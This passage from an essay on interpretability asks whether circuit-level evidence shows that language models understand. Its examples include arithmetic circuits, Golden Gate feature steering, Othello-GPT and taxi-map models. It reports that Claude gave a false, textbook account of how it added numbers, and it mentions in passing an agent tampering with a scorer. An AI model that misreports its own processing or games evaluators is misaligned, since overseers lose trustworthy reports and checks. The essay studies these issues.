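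*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar method in an image generator that adds numbers presented as pictures. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that three general language models do ordinary addition in a related way. But a system's success doesn't show which method it uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

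Dr Decode would be pleased with Nanda and colleagues' network, because it has replaced a table with something like a formula. But the network can't use a sum for anything, so it lacks the integration with other knowledge that Stich treated as a mark of belief. A language model can use sums to answer other questions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that the same 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B handle both plain sums and questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" The model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

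### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. It uses two paths in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path considers only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.
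3. The model combines the results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they do as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the correct sum were 95 and the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A model that adds this way should therefore be wrong by exactly ten when its estimate is poor.

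When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. But the features that produced the 95 were the same ones as before. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them "in its head".

Claude's answer is a false account of what it did, so an examiner can't treat a model's explanation as a record of its processing. The case also shows that a model can explain a sum with one mechanism and calculate it with another. A pupil who explains carrying correctly will probably add correctly, because she normally uses the method she describes, but the same explanation from a model is weaker evidence that it can add.

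The mismatch does not show that Claude fails to understand addition. The school method gives a good reason to believe the answer is 95, even though Claude didn't use that method to find it. The shoppers who praised identical stockings were also wrong about what had influenced them, and we don't conclude that they understood nothing about stockings. The two-path method isn't a shortcut either, because the paths together track what makes the answer right.

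Claude also uses these features outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The reference contains no explicit sum, so the model must have detected that it needed one. By Stich's standard of integration, this is better evidence of understanding than the textbook explanation.

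### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Queloz and Beckmann gathered evidence from inside models for each of their three tiers of understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest levels only for this bridge. To check that the feature affected what Claude wrote, the researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked Claude about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

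*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, as when features for Michael Jordan activate a feature for basketball. It also includes tracking changes, and the best evidence of this is Othello-GPT's internal board. Reading a board off a network's activity doesn't alone show that the network represents one, because scientists can also work out the position of jet streams from a climate model that contains no representation of them. But when researchers altered the internal board, the model's moves followed the altered version, which is good evidence that the model does represent it. The model seemed to rely less on its board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were then good enough.

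*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them, as the modular addition network does. This network reaches the top tier even though it can only do modular addition, so the tiers work better for classifying a system's understanding of one subject than for ranking whole systems.

Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish principles that a model learns in training from those it discovers while working on a new problem, and they thought models were weaker at discovery. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that this has changed, although those results come from observing behaviour, not from tracing circuits.

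### Many mechanisms, one answer

In their September 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every morning. The jurors leave notes on a table for the next day's group. Some are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. No juror grasps the whole case, but the last group has to deliver one verdict. In a model, each layer likewise adds its results to a shared store that later layers read. Queloz and Beckmann call this *polyphony*, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to a single output.

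The two routes from Dallas to Austin are a simple example, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking one. The researchers searched GPT-2 for a small part that could do a given task by itself, then repeated the search while discouraging reuse of the same connections. In twenty searches, they found several circuits that could each do the task and had little in common.

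We usually assume that a person's abilities in a subject have a common source. If a student explains a theorem well, we expect her to apply it well too, and if she can't apply it, we doubt that she understood it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these inferences are much less safe for models, because a model may use different mechanisms to explain something and to apply it.

A model may fail a behavioural test even though it has a good mechanism for the task. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on Manhattan taxi routes and found that it did badly when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it had not learned the city's true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal activity and traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on that map. In other cases, a good mechanism is active but worse ones outweigh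 it, as Rai and colleagues found when language models failed to balance brackets. By amplifying the reliable mechanisms, they could raise accuracy from roughly zero to nearly 100 per cent.

Success may also hide a bad method. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but it relied partly on actors' names, and replacing a name often reversed its classification.

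Evidence from inside a model can mislead too. If researchers find a good circuit and then see the model answer without it, they may wrongly conclude that no other good circuit produced the answer. They may also find a crude rule and conclude that the whole method is crude, even when it isn't. When Claude adds numbers, for example, a rough estimate is part of a method that gets the exact answer.

Polyphony could easily be used to excuse any mistake, because there might always be a good circuit that nobody has found. We should believe there is one only when someone finds it and shows that strengthening it corrects the errors, as Rai and colleagues did. Polyphony mainly undermines the inference from success at one task to success at another. It does little to weaken the evidence from many varied successes at one task. If a model correctly adds whatever numbers an examiner chooses, its mechanisms,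 however many there are, must together track sums.

### The argument from trust

Some people consider it idle to ask whether models understand, as long as they give useful answers. Others think we should describe models only in mathematical or statistical terms. Queloz and Beckmann reply with the case of a doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from a model:

1. The doctor has to decide whether to trust this diagnosis.
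2. A mathematical description of the model does not help her, because it applies equally to good and bad diagnoses.
3. The model's record is not enough either. A benchmark score of 95 per cent may come partly from shortcuts, and she can't tell which past cases resemble this one without knowing what the patient has.
4. She must therefore ask what kind of process produced the diagnosis, such as whether it responds to the causes of the disease or only to words that often occur together.
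5. These are the questions philosophers ask to distinguish understanding from parroting.
6. So she has brought back the concept of understanding, even if she avoids the word.

The third step claims too much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because its record was good enough. A good record can also justify trust in a model, at least for ordinary cases. But the doctor in the example consults the model because her case is unusual, and a record helps least with unusual cases. The argument therefore shows that the concept is very useful for deciding when to trust a model, but not that it is indispensable. It also supports keeping only the concept of functional understanding, since the doctor does not need to know whether the model has experiences.

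In one such case, Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the question didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, a symptom of bile disorders, which the model had also represented. The original answer therefore depended on a representation of the right disease. The researchers warn that this is one textbook case and doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

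Queloz and Beckmann's standard for understanding is *sound circuitry*. Circuitry is sound for a task if its states correspond non-accidentally to the things and relationships that matter for the task, and if it uses this correspondence in a way that would reliably produce correct results. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case activates such circuitry in the right way and the circuitry controls the output. Several crude mechanisms can together count as sound, and the model may use different ones on different occasions.

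They then distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which increases with the accuracy and generality of its circuitry, from its *hold*, which is how reliably the model uses that circuitry. The taxi model had a good map but a weak hold. A model that reliably used a shallow method might make just as many mistakes, but it would need better circuitry, whereas the taxi model needed to use its existing circuitry more reliably.

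Even a deep and firmly held understanding does not make a model trustworthy in every respect. For example, an agent that tampers with a scorer may understand the scorer very well.

### Is a circuit only a part?

A sceptic could object that circuits are subpersonal, so a sound circuit shows only that some part of the model works well. English speakers have reliable brain mechanisms for deciding whether "she" can refer to Ann, and these control how they interpret sentences. The mechanisms appear to meet Queloz and Beckmann's standard, yet few speakers understand the grammar they apply. A pocket calculator appears to meet the standard for addition, but hardly anyone thinks it understands addition.

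These examples suggest that a model can contain sound circuitry without the whole system understanding what the circuitry tracks. Internal evidence is still relevant, because it can show how widely the model uses the circuitry's results. Unlike an ordinary speaker, a linguist can use the grammatical rule in the rest of her thinking, and researchers can look for the same difference inside a model. They found some of this integration, which a calculator lacks, when Claude used its addition features to work out the date of a journal. A better standard would require sound circuitry whose results are available to the model for many other purposes.

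Grzankowski also urges AI researchers to look beyond the lowest-level computations for representations that could support personal-level explanations, such as "Sam is waving a book around because Sam wants to swat a fly."

How much such research can settle depends on what someone means by understanding. On a model-based account, it can answer the question directly. On an ability-based account, it gives only indirect evidence, but it helps predict how the model will do on untested questions. It can't settle the matter if understanding also depends on a system's history, as in the example of the AI therapist.

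### Circuits and experience

People who hold that understanding requires experience will say that no circuit diagram can show experience. They could not learn whether Chatbot Z felt anything even with full access to its weights. Finding a feature for grief would show that a model distinguishes grief from other subjects, and perhaps that it uses the distinction well, but not that it has ever felt grief.

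A diagram of a human brain would not show experience either. Scientists connect brain activity with experience largely by asking people what they experience, but Birch's gaming problem makes such reports unreliable when they come from language models. Researchers also made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up one feature, which is another reason to doubt what it reports about itself.

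Interpretability could still help researchers look for the deep computational markers that Birch recommends, but their findings would be only as convincing as the theory of consciousness they relied on.
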